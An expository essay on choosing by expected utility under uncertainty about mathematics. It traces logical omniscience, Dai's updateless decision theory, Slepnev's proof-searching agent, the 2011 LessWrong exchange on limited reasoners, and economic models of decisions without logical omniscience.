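# Choosing by Expected Utility with the Probability Answers of a Limited Reasoner

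## Background: expected utility and uncertainty about mathematics

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its actions will lead to. The agent assigns each possible outcome of an action a probability and a utility (a number for how much it values the outcome), then takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists mostly apply the theory to uncertainty about the world, such as tomorrow's weather or the next card. But an agent can also be uncertain about mathematics. It may not know whether a large number is prime or what a program will print, even though the definition of a prime and the text of the program determine the answer. A machine that decides by reasoning about programs, including its own, constantly faces this kind of uncertainty. In 2011, contributors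 to LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed that such a machine could still choose by expected utility, using probabilities from a procedure with a fixed limit on computation.

### Expected utility

The probabilities in question attach to sentences, meaning statements that are either true or false: "it will rain on Saturday", or "82,717 is prime". A probability assignment gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the agent is that it is true. If an action *a* has the possible outcomes *o₁*, *o₂* and so on, its expected utility is

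EU(*a*) = P(*o₁*) × U(*o₁*) + P(*o₂*) × U(*o₂*) + …

where P stands for probability and U for utility.

The organiser of an outdoor concert must decide on Friday whether to hire a tent for Saturday. She gives rain on Saturday a probability of 0.3. With a tent, the day is worth 70 to her if it rains and 80 if it stays dry (the tent costs money and spoils the view). Without one, it is worth 0 if it rains and 100 if it stays dry.

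- Tent: 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 80 = 77
- No tent: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70

So she hires the tent. The two sums are equal when the probability of rain is 2/9, or about 0.22, so she would hire it whether the probability was 0.25 or 0.9. A fairly bad estimate of the chance of rain can lead her to the same action as a good one if both are on the same side of 2/9.

The theory specifies which action to take but leaves open how the agent arrives at it. *Bounded Rationality*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, points out that habits and rules of thumb often pick the best action without multiplying probabilities by utilities. For example, someone can reach the spot where a ball will land by moving so that the angle to the ball stays within a certain range, without computing its path. The machine in the 2011 proposal does calculate expected utilities, so it needs a number for every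 probability in the calculation.

### Coherence and sure loss

Not just any collection of numbers between 0 and 1 will serve. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, states the laws of probability in three clauses:

1. A logical truth has probability 1.
2. A logical falsehood has probability 0.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

An assignment that satisfies these laws is coherent. Other rules follow from the laws. "A or not A" is a logical truth and "A and not A" is a logical falsehood, so P(not A) = 1 − P(A). Suppose that A logically implies B. Then "not A, or B" is a logical truth, so 1 = P(not A) + P(B) − P(not A and B). Substituting 1 − P(A) for P(not A) gives P(B) = P(A) + P(not A and B). The last term cannot be negative, so B is at least as probable as A. Logically equivalent sentences imply each other, so they have the same probability.

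A sure loss, or Dutch book, is a set of bets that are each acceptable by the reasoner's own probabilities but together lose money whatever is true. For example, a reasoner who assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain will pay 59 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 59 cents for one worth a dollar if it does not. The two tickets cost $1.18 and exactly one of them pays a dollar, so the reasoner loses 18 cents whether or not it rains.

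Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued for the laws of probability on the grounds that a reasoner whose probabilities permit a sure loss is irrational, and that only coherent probabilities rule out such a loss. Pettigrew does not endorse arguments of this type, but he counts them among the main sources of pressure to accept all the laws, including the first, which creates the problem with uncertainty about mathematics.

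### Logical omniscience

The first law covers every logical truth, however long its shortest proof, and not only obvious ones like "it will rain or it will not". A coherent reasoner must therefore be logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If it is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, it must be certain of everything that follows from them, including whether any given number is prime and what every digit of pi is.

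*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this constraint with the sentence D, "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If D is true, it follows from "1 + 1 = 2", as every mathematical truth does, so by the rule derived above it must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2" and therefore has probability 1. If D is false, the same reasoning gives "not D" probability 1, so D has probability 0. Someone who has never computed the digit would like to assign D a probability of about one in ten, but ordinary probability theory does not allow it.

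*Bounded Rationality* gives an example in which a person has ten seconds to name the prime factors of 82,717 and wins £100 for getting them right. Anyone can say "181 and 457", and the correctness of that answer follows from simple facts of which nearly everyone is sure. A coherent maximiser of expected utility who wanted the money would therefore give the answer immediately, but most people would not win the £100. In chess, Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force a draw. Two logically omniscient players who cared only about winning would know which of these holds, so they would agree a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move.

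People accepted this assumption partly because it does no harm in the problems to which they first applied the theory. In Pettigrew's example, someone chooses between hypotheses about a coin's bias after a run of tosses. The possible results are easy to list, and anyone who understands the set-up can see the logical relations among them. The assumption is much less plausible for a first-year logic student who meets Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), and starts to draw up its truth table. The formula is a logical truth, so the laws require the student to be certain of it from the outset, yet it is not irrational for the student to grow more confident with each of the four rows.

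Philosophers disagree about whether logical omniscience survives as an ideal. Pettigrew keeps it for agents with no limits on computation or storage, whereas Dogramaci (2018) argues in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that it is indefensible even as a demand on ideally rational agents. The dispute hardly matters for a machine with limited resources, because it will run out of time before it has drawn all the consequences of what it knows. A faster processor would not remove this limit, since several natural ways of assigning coherent probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic provably lead to assignments that no program can compute (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*).

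### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty about the world using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker who knows exactly which program the computer runs can be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that he did not see. He can also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and he has not done the calculation. He has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but he can work out the digit by thinking longer, without observing anything more.

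Most real problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. A poker player who does not know her opponent's cards is uncertain about the world. If she saw the cards but had not yet worked out the best hand they make, her remaining uncertainty would be logical. In chess both players see the whole board, so their uncertainty about the result of perfect play is entirely logical.

A reasoner's probabilities might change through thought alone. Suppose that a reasoner is given a 200-digit number and has too little time for a proper primality test (a modern computer can run one quickly, so the time limit must be very short). Roughly one in 460 numbers of this length is prime, so one in 460 is a sensible initial probability for "this number is prime". The reasoner then checks every prime below 100 and finds that none divides the number. About one in 55 of the numbers that pass this check are prime, so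 the sensible probability has risen eightfold without any new observation of the world. If the number had been divisible by 7, the probability would have dropped to 0. A coherent assignment would have given the statement a probability of 1 or 0 from the start, because the number was always either prime or not.

A puzzle in LessWrong's reference entry on logical uncertainty suggests that a reasoner that gives up omniscience must change other rules of reasoning too. In the puzzle, a bettor gives probability 0.5 to the googolth digit of pi being odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). One of the two possibilities, odd or even, is logically false, and in classical logic a falsehood implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. Because the false possibility has probability 0.5, a bet on the digit seems to be worth at least 500 million dollars. This absurd conclusion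 seems to arise because the argument assumes the bettor doesn't know which possibility is false, yet lets her use consequences that follow only from its being false. A reasoner that is allowed to be ignorant of the digit must also be ignorant of those consequences, and it is not obvious which of the old rules it can then keep.

### Theorem provers and limited reasoners

Computer scientists have used theorem provers for decades. A theorem prover is a program that searches for formal proofs and outputs a statement only when it has proved it. If the prover works as intended and the axioms are true, any statement it outputs is true, but it may output nothing.

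The annual world championship for such programs gives an idea of how often that happens. *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon in July with twenty-three systems. The provers run without human help, under a time limit of at least 120 seconds for each problem. The organisers test them beforehand on false conjectures, and a system that reports a proof of one has to be repaired or withdrawn. The organisers also prefer problems that some provers can solve and others cannot. TPTP, the problem library behind the competition, published the 2025 results. In one category, every problem was a theorem, so each unsolved problem was a provable statement that the prover failed to prove. Vampire 5.0 solved 87 of the 100 problems, E 3.3.0 solved 68 and Leo-III solved 52.

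When a prover finds no proof, the statement may be false or may just need a longer search. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025) covers about 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Short first runs settled nearly all of them. Vampire then proved another 2,390 implications among the remaining questions when given up to ten minutes for each. An agent that had answered "no" whenever the short runs found no proof would have been wrong about all 2,390.

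The gap matters to an agent that acts on proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. FairBot and its time-limited variants act only on whether they find a proof within the budget. They therefore treat an opponent that would almost certainly cooperate, but whose code is a little too long to analyse, the same as one that would certainly defect.

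A limited reasoner is a procedure that, within a fixed budget of computation, returns a number between 0 and 1 as its answer to any question. If asked whether the 200-digit number is prime, for example, it might divide the number by a few small primes and return 1/55. It treats questions about the weather, arithmetic and the output of a program the same way.

A limited reasoner answers questions one at a time, as they come in, because a full table of probabilities would need an entry for every combination of true and false among the sentences it covers. *Bounded Rationality* calculates that 50 independent sentences would require 1,125,899,906,842,624 entries. But a procedure that answers on demand can contradict itself. It might return 0.02 for "this number is prime" and then, using a different method, 0.9 for "this number has a divisor other than 1 and itself". The two probabilities should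 add up to 1, but the definition of a limited reasoner doesn't guarantee that they will.

A limited reasoner outputs its probabilities as numbers, so anyone can check whether two of them clash. It can be unclear what probabilities a person assigns. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, cautions that "credence" (a person's degree of confidence) is a theoretical term and that we observe only behaviour, such as someone saying that he does not know the 12th digit of pi or blundering at chess. Whether his credences break the laws of probability is a matter of interpretation.

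A program that answered 0.5 to every question would satisfy the definition, but an agent that relied on it would choose badly. Better procedures exist, but even their answers come without proofs and may conflict with one another. Still, they always give the agent a number to put into the expected-utility sum, whereas a prover would often give it none. Can an agent use these numbers in place of proofs to choose an action?

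## From a theorem prover to probability answers

The idea of choosing by such numbers is older than the 2011 exchange. In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, published a design for a decision-making program that maximised expected utility under uncertainty about mathematics, but he didn't specify where the probabilities would come from. In 2010 two other contributors to LessWrong worked out a version that used proofs instead of probabilities. The 2011 proposal replaced the theorem prover in that version with a limited reasoner.

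### Dai's design

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai takes the position of a program S that has to make a decision. S can read its own source code and an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return some output Y. To compare Y with another output Z, it works out what follows from returning each. Most directly, programs that call S as a subroutine receive Y instead of Z and continue from there. Choosing an output for S also fixes what is returned by any differently written subroutine in another program that always gives the same output as S, even if the two never exchange information. Dai calls these wider effects logical consequences.

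The designers model the physical world as another program, with S running somewhere inside it. If they are unsure which program describes the universe, they can give S a weighted list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on.

Ordinary uncertainty fits into this scheme too. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability of red, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Dai writes the game as a short program in which a single number fixes the order of the balls. The best outputs are 5/10 for the first draw, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, which are the fractions of red balls left in the urn. The agent finds them by working out which outputs give the best average score over all possible orders. The design, which later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), needs no separate rule for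 updating probabilities after an observation.

To choose well, S would have to know how each program on its list would run if it returned Y. Often it can't, because it is not logically omniscient. Dai filled this gap with a subroutine that he called a "mathematical intuition". For each candidate output Y, the subroutine examines the programs and forms a probability distribution P_Y over their possible execution histories. An execution history, E1 for P1 and E2 for P2, is a complete record of how a program runs. The utility function U assigns a number to every combination of histories, and S returns the Y with the highest value of

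Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

where the sum runs over all the combinations. This is the calculation that the concert organiser made about the tent, with execution histories in place of the weather.

Dai's formula assumes that an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics by maximising expected utility. He did not claim to have shown that the formula was right, and he called the assumption a "temporary placeholder" until someone solved the problem. He also gave no method for producing P_Y.

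### An agent that searches for proofs

In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev described an agent that does not use a mathematical intuition. His post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* has two deterministic programs. The first, agent(), returns a whole number that stands for an action. The second, world(), calls agent() and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both programs, and its task is to maximize the number that world() returns.

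Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box and either a million dollars or nothing in a second box. The player can take the second box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). The predictor puts in the million only if it foresees that the player will take the second box alone. Because agent() returns the same number every time, the predictor can simply run it in advance, and the whole problem fits into a few lines:

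```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        second_box = 1000000
    else:
        second_box = 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return second_box
    return second_box + 1000
```

The agent searches for formal proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U". When the search ends, it returns the A from the proved statement with the largest U. In Newcomb's problem, it can easily prove that action 1 implies 1,000,000 and that action 2 implies 1,000, so it returns 1 and gets the million. It doesn't need to look at its own code to find these proofs.

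The agent does not return 2, so one of the two statements has a false premise. A false premise implies anything, as in the puzzle about the googolth digit of pi. Why, then, does the agent not prove that action 2 implies a billion and take both boxes?

Suppose it did. A billion would be the largest U it had found, so it would return 2. The premise would then be true, world() would return 1,000, and the agent would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible if its axioms are true. Nor can it prove two different utilities for the same action. Together they would show that the action leads to a contradiction, and with a few more steps the agent could prove any utility for that action, however large. It would then take the action and again falsify something it had proved. (This assumes that the length limit leaves room for the extra steps.)

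The implication the agent acts on is true, and the agent makes its premise true by acting, so world() is guaranteed to return exactly the utility in the proof. This guarantee covers only the action taken, so a misleading proof about another action can still lead the agent to a poor choice.

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) asked what such an agent can be said to control. The program world() takes no parameters, so its code alone determines its output. Replacing each call to agent() in world() with the agent's code would leave a program with nothing that looks like a variable anyone could set.

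Commenters on both posts suggested a simpler method: replace the calls to agent() with each possible action in turn, run the result, and pick the action with the highest return. This works for the program above, but Nesov replied with a variant in which the predictor runs agent2(), a program that always returns the same number as agent() but is written differently. The simpler method would replace only the calls to agent(). The contents of the second box depend on agent2(), so they would be the same in each trial, and taking both boxes would always seem to be worth $1,000 more. An agent that proves the two programs have the same output takes only the second box and gets the million. This is why Nesov wanted the agent to work out for itself how the world depends on its action, and thought it a mistake to write that dependence into the problem.

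Nesov says the agent controls the output of world(), even though that output was fixed all along. The agent usually cannot work out the output in advance, but it can make "agent() = 1" true by returning 1, which also settles everything it has proved to follow from that statement. He called this ambient control because the agent can affect the world through any part of the program that depends logically on its decision, including parts where its own code does not appear.

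All of this requires proofs, and Slepnev agreed that his scheme was impractical. Will Sawin, commenting on Nesov's post, thought the most pressing question was what to do in complicated worlds where the agent cannot find the proofs in a reasonable time. He suggested "a proof system for uncertain proofs".

The difficulty already appears in a very small world. Suppose that action 1 is worth 60, while action 2 is worth 100 if a certain number N is prime and 0 if it is not:

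```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 60
    if is_prime(N):
        return 100
    return 0
```

Suppose N is a little under a million. Dividing it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000 would show whether it is prime, but the prover runs out of time first. It has proved that action 1 implies a utility of 60 but has not proved a utility for action 2, so the agent takes action 1. An agent that compares the highest provable lower bounds would do the same, because the best it could prove about action 2 is that its utility is at least 0. Neither agent can use evidence that N is probably prime.

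### The exchange of April 2011

On 2 April 2011 the computer scientist Paul Christiano posted *Where does uncertainty come from* on LessWrong. In the comments Dai agreed that uncertainty about mathematics was a central problem, and said it was little discussed because people lacked new ideas. Christiano replied that people could treat the hard part as a black box and start on easier questions, such as how to make ambient control work with probabilistic beliefs.

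Asked for details, he described an algorithm that does inference for some amount of time and can then answer any query of the form "What is the probability of A?". This is a limited reasoner. An agent could use it in place of the theorem prover, he suggested, and choose the action with the highest expected utility under the conditional probabilities that the answers imply. The conditional probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), or the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B is also true. In Slepnev's notation, the expected utility of an action *a* becomes

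EU(*a*) = Σ *u* × P(world() = *u* given agent() = *a*)

where the sum runs over the possible utilities *u*.

The reasoner's probabilities for the implications that the prover tried to prove would be useless for comparing actions. A commenter under Slepnev's post found the problem in 2010. An implication with a false premise counts as true, so if a coherent reasoner gives probability 0.9 to the agent taking action 1, it must give at least 0.9 to "action 2 implies a utility of *u*" for every *u*.

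In the commenter's own example, the world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A perverse reasoner might give 99 per cent to "action 1 implies 1" and 99 per cent to "action 2 implies 5". The agent would then take action 2 and get 5. Both statements would be true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1, so the reasoner could not be faulted for believing falsehoods. Conditional probabilities remove the automatic 0.9, but a reasoner could still give absurd ones for an action if it is nearly certain the agent will not take it.

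Slepnev had thought over Dai's explanation of the mathematical intuition subroutine and concluded that the idea could not work. A proof that it worked would have to assume that the subroutine was far better behaved than actual mathematical intuition is.

Christiano expressed his version of this worry as two questions about the algorithm. How would it have to represent its probability distribution, which is only implicit in its answers? And how inconsistent could that distribution be before it no longer made sense to use the algorithm with UDT?

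Dai answered that he had done exactly this in his first post on UDT, in the paragraph with the formula. Christiano admitted that he had missed it, and thought he had never read the post. Dai was right that the two proposals use the same decision rule. But the 2009 design starts from P_Y, a finished distribution over execution histories, whereas Christiano's algorithm supplies only answers to individual questions. Christiano's two questions are about the gap between such answers and a distribution. They do not come up in Dai's post because Dai assumed there that the mathematical intuition delivers coherent probabilities.

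Christiano soon decided that the questions were not very extensive. He thought they came down to a puzzle about self-trust from earlier in the thread. The puzzle is whether an algorithm can be more than 90 per cent sure of the statement "if I give X a probability of 90 per cent, then X is true" without automatically concluding X with that probability. He seems to have dismissed the questions too quickly. A reasoner can give inconsistent answers about whether a number is prime and what its divisors are, regardless of what it believes about its own reliability, and the agent still has to decide whether to act on those answers.

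Dai also wondered whether it made sense to assign probabilities to mathematical statements at all. He was not sure that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual basis for expected utility, hold for uncertainty about such statements.

Christiano also wanted probabilities so that an agent could deal with other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Slepnev had already written a program that cooperates by looking for a proof that the other player will make the same choice. Christiano found that solution too specific and wanted a general proof-based agent that would cooperate with a slightly different version of itself, such as a copy with a different limit on proof length.

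He doubted that such agents would cooperate. To predict the other player, each would have to rule out that the other finds a proof that defecting is worth, say, 100,000. Inconsistent axioms would allow such a proof, so ruling it out would require proving the axioms consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the usual axioms for arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent. Christiano thought it would be reasonable for the agents to make "some probabilistic assumption of consistency" and cooperate on that basis, but he had no way to formalise this.

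Another participant thought Christiano had misdiagnosed the problem, because an agent could act as soon as it had proved one consequence for each available action, whatever else inconsistent axioms might let it prove. Christiano asked whether such a set of proofs exists in any realistic case. The participant did not expect an agent to find one in a reasonable time, but thought it often could if it had long enough, which is little help to a machine with a deadline. But the probabilistic alternative was no further along. Christiano asked what properties of the inference algorithm would make it possible to prove that two UDT agents cooperate, and he knew of none even for agents that reason by proof.

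### Acting on a probability of 0.7

The choice that depends on whether N is prime is much easier, since there is no second agent to predict and the agent's action doesn't affect whether N is prime. Suppose a limited reasoner replaces the prover and has time to divide N by the first fifty primes, from 2 to 229, none of which divides it. Roughly 70 per cent of the numbers just under a million that pass this test are prime, so the reasoner answers 0.7.

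- Action 1: 60
- Action 2: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

The agent takes action 2, as it would for any answer above 0.6.

Suppose there are a hundred such choices, each with a different number that has passed the test, and 70 of the numbers are prime. The proof-based agent takes action 1 every time and collects 6,000, while the agent with the limited reasoner takes action 2 every time and collects 7,000. An agent with time to finish the divisions would take action 2 for the 70 primes and action 1 for the rest, and would collect 8,800. The time limit therefore reduces the proof-based agent's total by 2,800, and fifty divisions per number are enough to recover 1,000 of that.

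The agent can also keep using the proofs it can find. A limited reasoner can run a prover for part of its budget and return probability 1 for anything it proves, presumably including the statement that action 1 yields 60.

The new agent loses the guarantee that Slepnev's agent had. Slepnev's agent takes action 1 because it has proved that taking action 1 implies world() returns 60, which holds if the axioms are true. The new agent takes action 2 because its expected utility is 70, but world() then returns either 100 or 0. In 30 of the hundred cases, the agent gets 0 when it could have had 60.

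Its advantage across the whole hundred also depends on how good the reasoner is. If the reasoner answered 0.7 for a hundred numbers of which only half were prime, the agent would collect 5,000 and would have done better to wait for proofs and settle for action 1. A weak prover can also leave an agent much worse off by failing to find a proof about the best action, but it cannot make the agent wrong about what its chosen action will yield.

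The agent also loses the protection against contradiction. Slepnev could argue that his agent will never prove two different utilities for one action, because it would then go on to prove something false. No such argument applies to a limited reasoner. Suppose the agent asks whether N has a divisor other than 1 and itself, instead of whether N is prime, and the reasoner uses a cruder method for this question and answers 0.5. Then N is prime with probability 0.5, action 2 has an expected utility of 50, and the agent should take action 1. The agent's choice depends on which of two equivalent questions it asks, even though N and the utilities are the same.

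## Whether expected utility applies to uncertainty about mathematics

When the agent calculated 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 for the number N, it treated "N is prime" like a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. In 2011 Dai doubted that this was legitimate, and Christiano replied with a procedure for reading the probabilities of mathematical statements off an agent's bets. The procedure deals with one of Dai's two objections. The other depends on when two bets count as the same, a question economists had begun to study in the 1990s.

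### Reading a probability off a bet

Dai thought probabilities clearly made sense in at least one mathematical case, that of a pseudorandom number generator. This is a program that expands a short random seed into a long string of bits that no practical test can distinguish from coin tosses. A logically omniscient reasoner who had seen enough of the string could deduce the seed and predict the next bit almost with certainty. But anyone with a realistic amount of computing time is justified in giving probability 0.5 to the next bit being 1. In *Where does uncertainty come from*, Dai asked how far such examples generalise.

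Christiano suggested finding the highest odds at which the agent would bet on each statement and working with the number those odds imply. Dai objected that no single odds exist, because he was risk averse and the odds he would accept depended on the size of the bet.

Suppose a woman owns $100 and her utility for money is the square root of her total wealth. She gives probability 0.5 to the next bit being 1. A ticket that pays $44 if the bit is 1 gives her an expected utility of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11, the same as owning $121, so she would swap the ticket for $21, about 48 per cent of the prize. If the prize is $800, her expected utility is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, the same as owning $400, so she would swap the ticket for $300, or 37.5 per cent of the prize. Her probability is 0.5 both times, but dividing the price by the prize to estimate it would give about 0.48 for the first ticket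 and 0.375 for the second.

Christiano's procedure measures the stakes in utility instead. The agent chooses between an outcome A for certain and a bet that gives B if statement X is true and C if X is false. The utilities of all three outcomes are known, and B is better than C. If the agent is indifferent between A and the bet, then

u(A) = P(X) × u(B) + (1 − P(X)) × u(C)

and therefore

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

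For the two tickets, this gives (11 − 10) / (12 − 10) = 0.5 and (20 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.5. The choice of utility scale doesn't matter either, since the ratio stays the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by the same positive number.

Dai had already granted that a utility function could account for his risk aversion in this way if the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply, but he was not convinced that they do.

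Another participant doubted that people often bet on mathematical statements. Christiano answered that if he knew the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, every question he cared about might be mathematical. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against another program also has to bet on what that program will output, which is a mathematical question.

### The premises

Christiano's procedure yields probabilities that an agent can use in an expected-utility sum if four things are true:

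1. The agent has a utility function over outcomes, which an observer can find without asking about mathematics.
2. For every statement X, some outcome A makes the agent indifferent between A and the bet on X.
3. The number for X comes out the same whichever outcomes the observer uses.
4. The numbers for different statements fit together as the laws of probability require.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms support premise 1. They concern lotteries with known chances, such as bets on a fair coin. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must be transitive (if it prefers K to L and L to M, it prefers K to M). Continuity requires that if it prefers K to L and L to M, it prefers some mixture of K and M to L, and prefers L to some other mixture of K and M. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does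 not change the agent's preference between them. An agent that satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility.

But von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains, Ramsey and de Finetti instead derived probabilities from choices, using assumptions about utility. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts. Christiano's procedure takes its utilities from von Neumann and Morgenstern and then finds the probabilities as Ramsey did. An agent could therefore choose perfectly between gambles on coin flips and still fail premises 2 to 4.

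A limited reasoner easily satisfies Premise 2 because it returns a number for every question. Premise 3 can fail because a larger prize makes it worth calculating for longer, and the extra calculation may change the probability. This kind of failure has no counterpart with coins, and a reasoner with the same calculation budget for every question avoids it.

Premise 4 is controversial even outside mathematics. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that a fully rational person need not act on a single probability distribution. Such a person might prefer a bet on a fair coin to the same bet on either X or "not X". The formula then gives X and "not X" numbers that are each below 0.5, so they add up to less than 1. Mathematical statements raise a further difficulty, because the laws of probability allow them only probabilities of 0 and 1.

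### When two acts are the same act

Savage's way of describing choices creates a further difficulty. A state is a complete description of how the world might be, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Two options with the same consequence in every state are the same act, so an agent cannot prefer one to the other.

In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, the economist Barton Lipman (1999) gives an example of a mathematical bet. Someone must choose between $100 and a box containing f(1) dollars. A blackboard defines f(x) as 0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is x, and 200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1, so the box holds $200. Savage's theory describes an act by what it yields in each state. No logically consistent state has 1 as the digit, so the box yields $200 in every state. It is therefore the same act as $200 for certain, and the theory predicts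 that any rational person who likes money will take it.

Christiano's bets have the same problem. If N is prime, the bet "B if N is prime, C if it is not" yields B in every consistent state. An agent that would swap this bet for something slightly worse than B therefore seems to prefer less to more. The theory can describe the agent's uncertainty only if it distinguishes the bet from B.

Expected utility theory could cover uncertainty about mathematics by admitting inconsistent states, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called "impossible possible worlds". Lipman thinks simply adding them to Savage's list of states would cause problems. For bets on the first 10,000 digits of √2, he counts at least 100,000 states, only one of which is truly possible. An act that used to be one amount of money becomes a list of 100,000 amounts, and an agent with limited reasoning must rank all such lists.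 Some of the new states would also be very strange. If f(x) were 200x and the agent failed to see that f(1) is 200, the list would need a state in which 200 times 1 is not 200.

Savage's theory also relies on what the agent would prefer after learning that the true state is in a given set, whichever set that is. Lipman asks what anyone would prefer among three envelopes after learning that *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*, which is impossible. Savage suspected in 1967 that a theory without logical omniscience would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

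### Lipman's impossible worlds

Lipman derives the states from the agent's choices. He supposes that the agent receives a consistent set of statements, thinks about it in any way it likes, and then ranks the available acts. An observer records the ranking for each set the agent might receive. If the agent maximised expected utility over consistent states, logically equivalent sets would always produce the same ranking, because they would rule out the same states. When two equivalent sets produce different rankings, the agent has evidently missed the equivalence. Lipman then adds impossible worlds in which one set is true and the other false, so that the equivalences that hold across all the states are exactly those the agent recognises.

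Someone who takes the $100 instead of the box must think that f(1) might be 0, so the enlarged set has to include a world in which it is. (If all ten digits seem equally likely, the box is worth $180 on average, so only a very cautious person would take the $100.) The acts are still functions on the consistent states, so the agent has no more acts to rank than before, and no one has to ask it about the three impossible envelopes.

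Lipman can build all the impossible worlds from consistent ones if the agent at least recognises everything that follows from any single statement. Keeping only the statements that are true in all of several consistent worlds produces a world that leaves some questions open. Combining all the statements that are true in any of them produces a world in which contradictory statements are true together.

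For the agent to count as a maximiser of expected utility over the enlarged set, a utility function must represent its ranking of acts after each piece of information. The agent must also meet a condition that Lipman calls consistency, which concerns how informative it finds different statements. When J follows from I, the agent finds I at least as informative as J if adding J to I would not change its choices. Consistency requires this relation to be transitive, and it requires that if I is at least as informative as each of two statements separately, it is at least as informative as both together. With one mild extra assumption, these conditions are sufficient.

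Transitivity is a natural thing to ask of such a relation, but Lipman acknowledges that it excludes agents with a fixed amount of time for computation. Consider an agent that works through its information in order until its time runs out:

- From the digits of N, it has just enough time to add them up and find that the sum is a multiple of 3. Giving it this fact as well would change nothing, because it would still spend all its time on the addition.
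- From the fact that the digits add up to a multiple of 3, it has time to deduce that N is not prime. Giving it that conclusion as well would change nothing.
- By transitivity, adding "N is not prime" to the digits should change nothing either. But the agent did not get that far from the digits alone, so the news would change its bets.

A limited reasoner is just this kind of agent, so Lipman's theorem does not cover the case that matters most for Christiano's proposal.

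Even for the agents it covers, the theorem does not recover a probability like the answer 0.7. In one version of the proof, Lipman gives every state the same probability and sets utility equal to money, whatever the agent's choices are. He then matches the choices by adjusting what each act yields in the impossible worlds, since the theorem does not restrict these yields. He suggests restrictions on this step as further work. This freedom may be acceptable to an economist who wants a convenient description of somebody's behaviour, but the designer of Christiano's agent starts from the answers and needs to know which choices they justify.

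### Choosing between descriptions

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) drops the assumption that an agent chooses between functions on states. Its agent chooses between short programs of the form "if *t* then *a* else *b*", where *t* is a test such as "IBM's price-earnings ratio is 5". Christiano's bet, "if X then B else C", already has this form. Programs that always have the same effect can still be different strings of symbols, so the agent is free to prefer one to another.

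Their main axiom, cancellation, applies to two lists of programs. Suppose that, however the tests turn out, the programs in one list together carry out the same actions as the programs in the other. Then the agent may not prefer every program in the first list to its counterpart in the second. Blume and colleagues construct the states and outcomes, as well as the probabilities and utilities, from preferences that satisfy such axioms. They can also drop completeness, so that the agent may be unable to compare some programs, but they then need a set of probability distributions or utility functions instead of a single one of each.

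The model has been applied to an experiment on treatments for lung cancer. One group learned how many of 100 patients would be alive at various times after surgery or radiation, and 18 per cent preferred radiation. Another group got the same figures as numbers of deaths, and 44 per cent preferred radiation. The model treats "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as separate tests and does not require the agent to connect them.

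The reasoner that gave 0.7 to "N is prime" and 0.5 to "N has a divisor other than 1 and itself" fits the model in the same way. The answers add up to 1.2, so at least 0.2 probability must go to states in which N is prime and also has such a divisor. Once the model includes those states, the two answers are coherent. But the agent would then give up 0.19 units of utility for a ticket worth 1 if N is both, and the ticket can never win. Blume and colleagues can remove the impossible states by adding to the model a list of statements that the agent takes for granted. If the agent takes for granted that exactly one of the two statements about N is true, its answers must add up to 1.

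For most of their results, they assume that the agent handles "and" and "not" correctly. This is still a lot to ask, because an agent short of time cannot check every combination of test results to see whether two lists of programs match. For reasoners with limited resources, they allow states in which a test and its negation are both true, or neither is.

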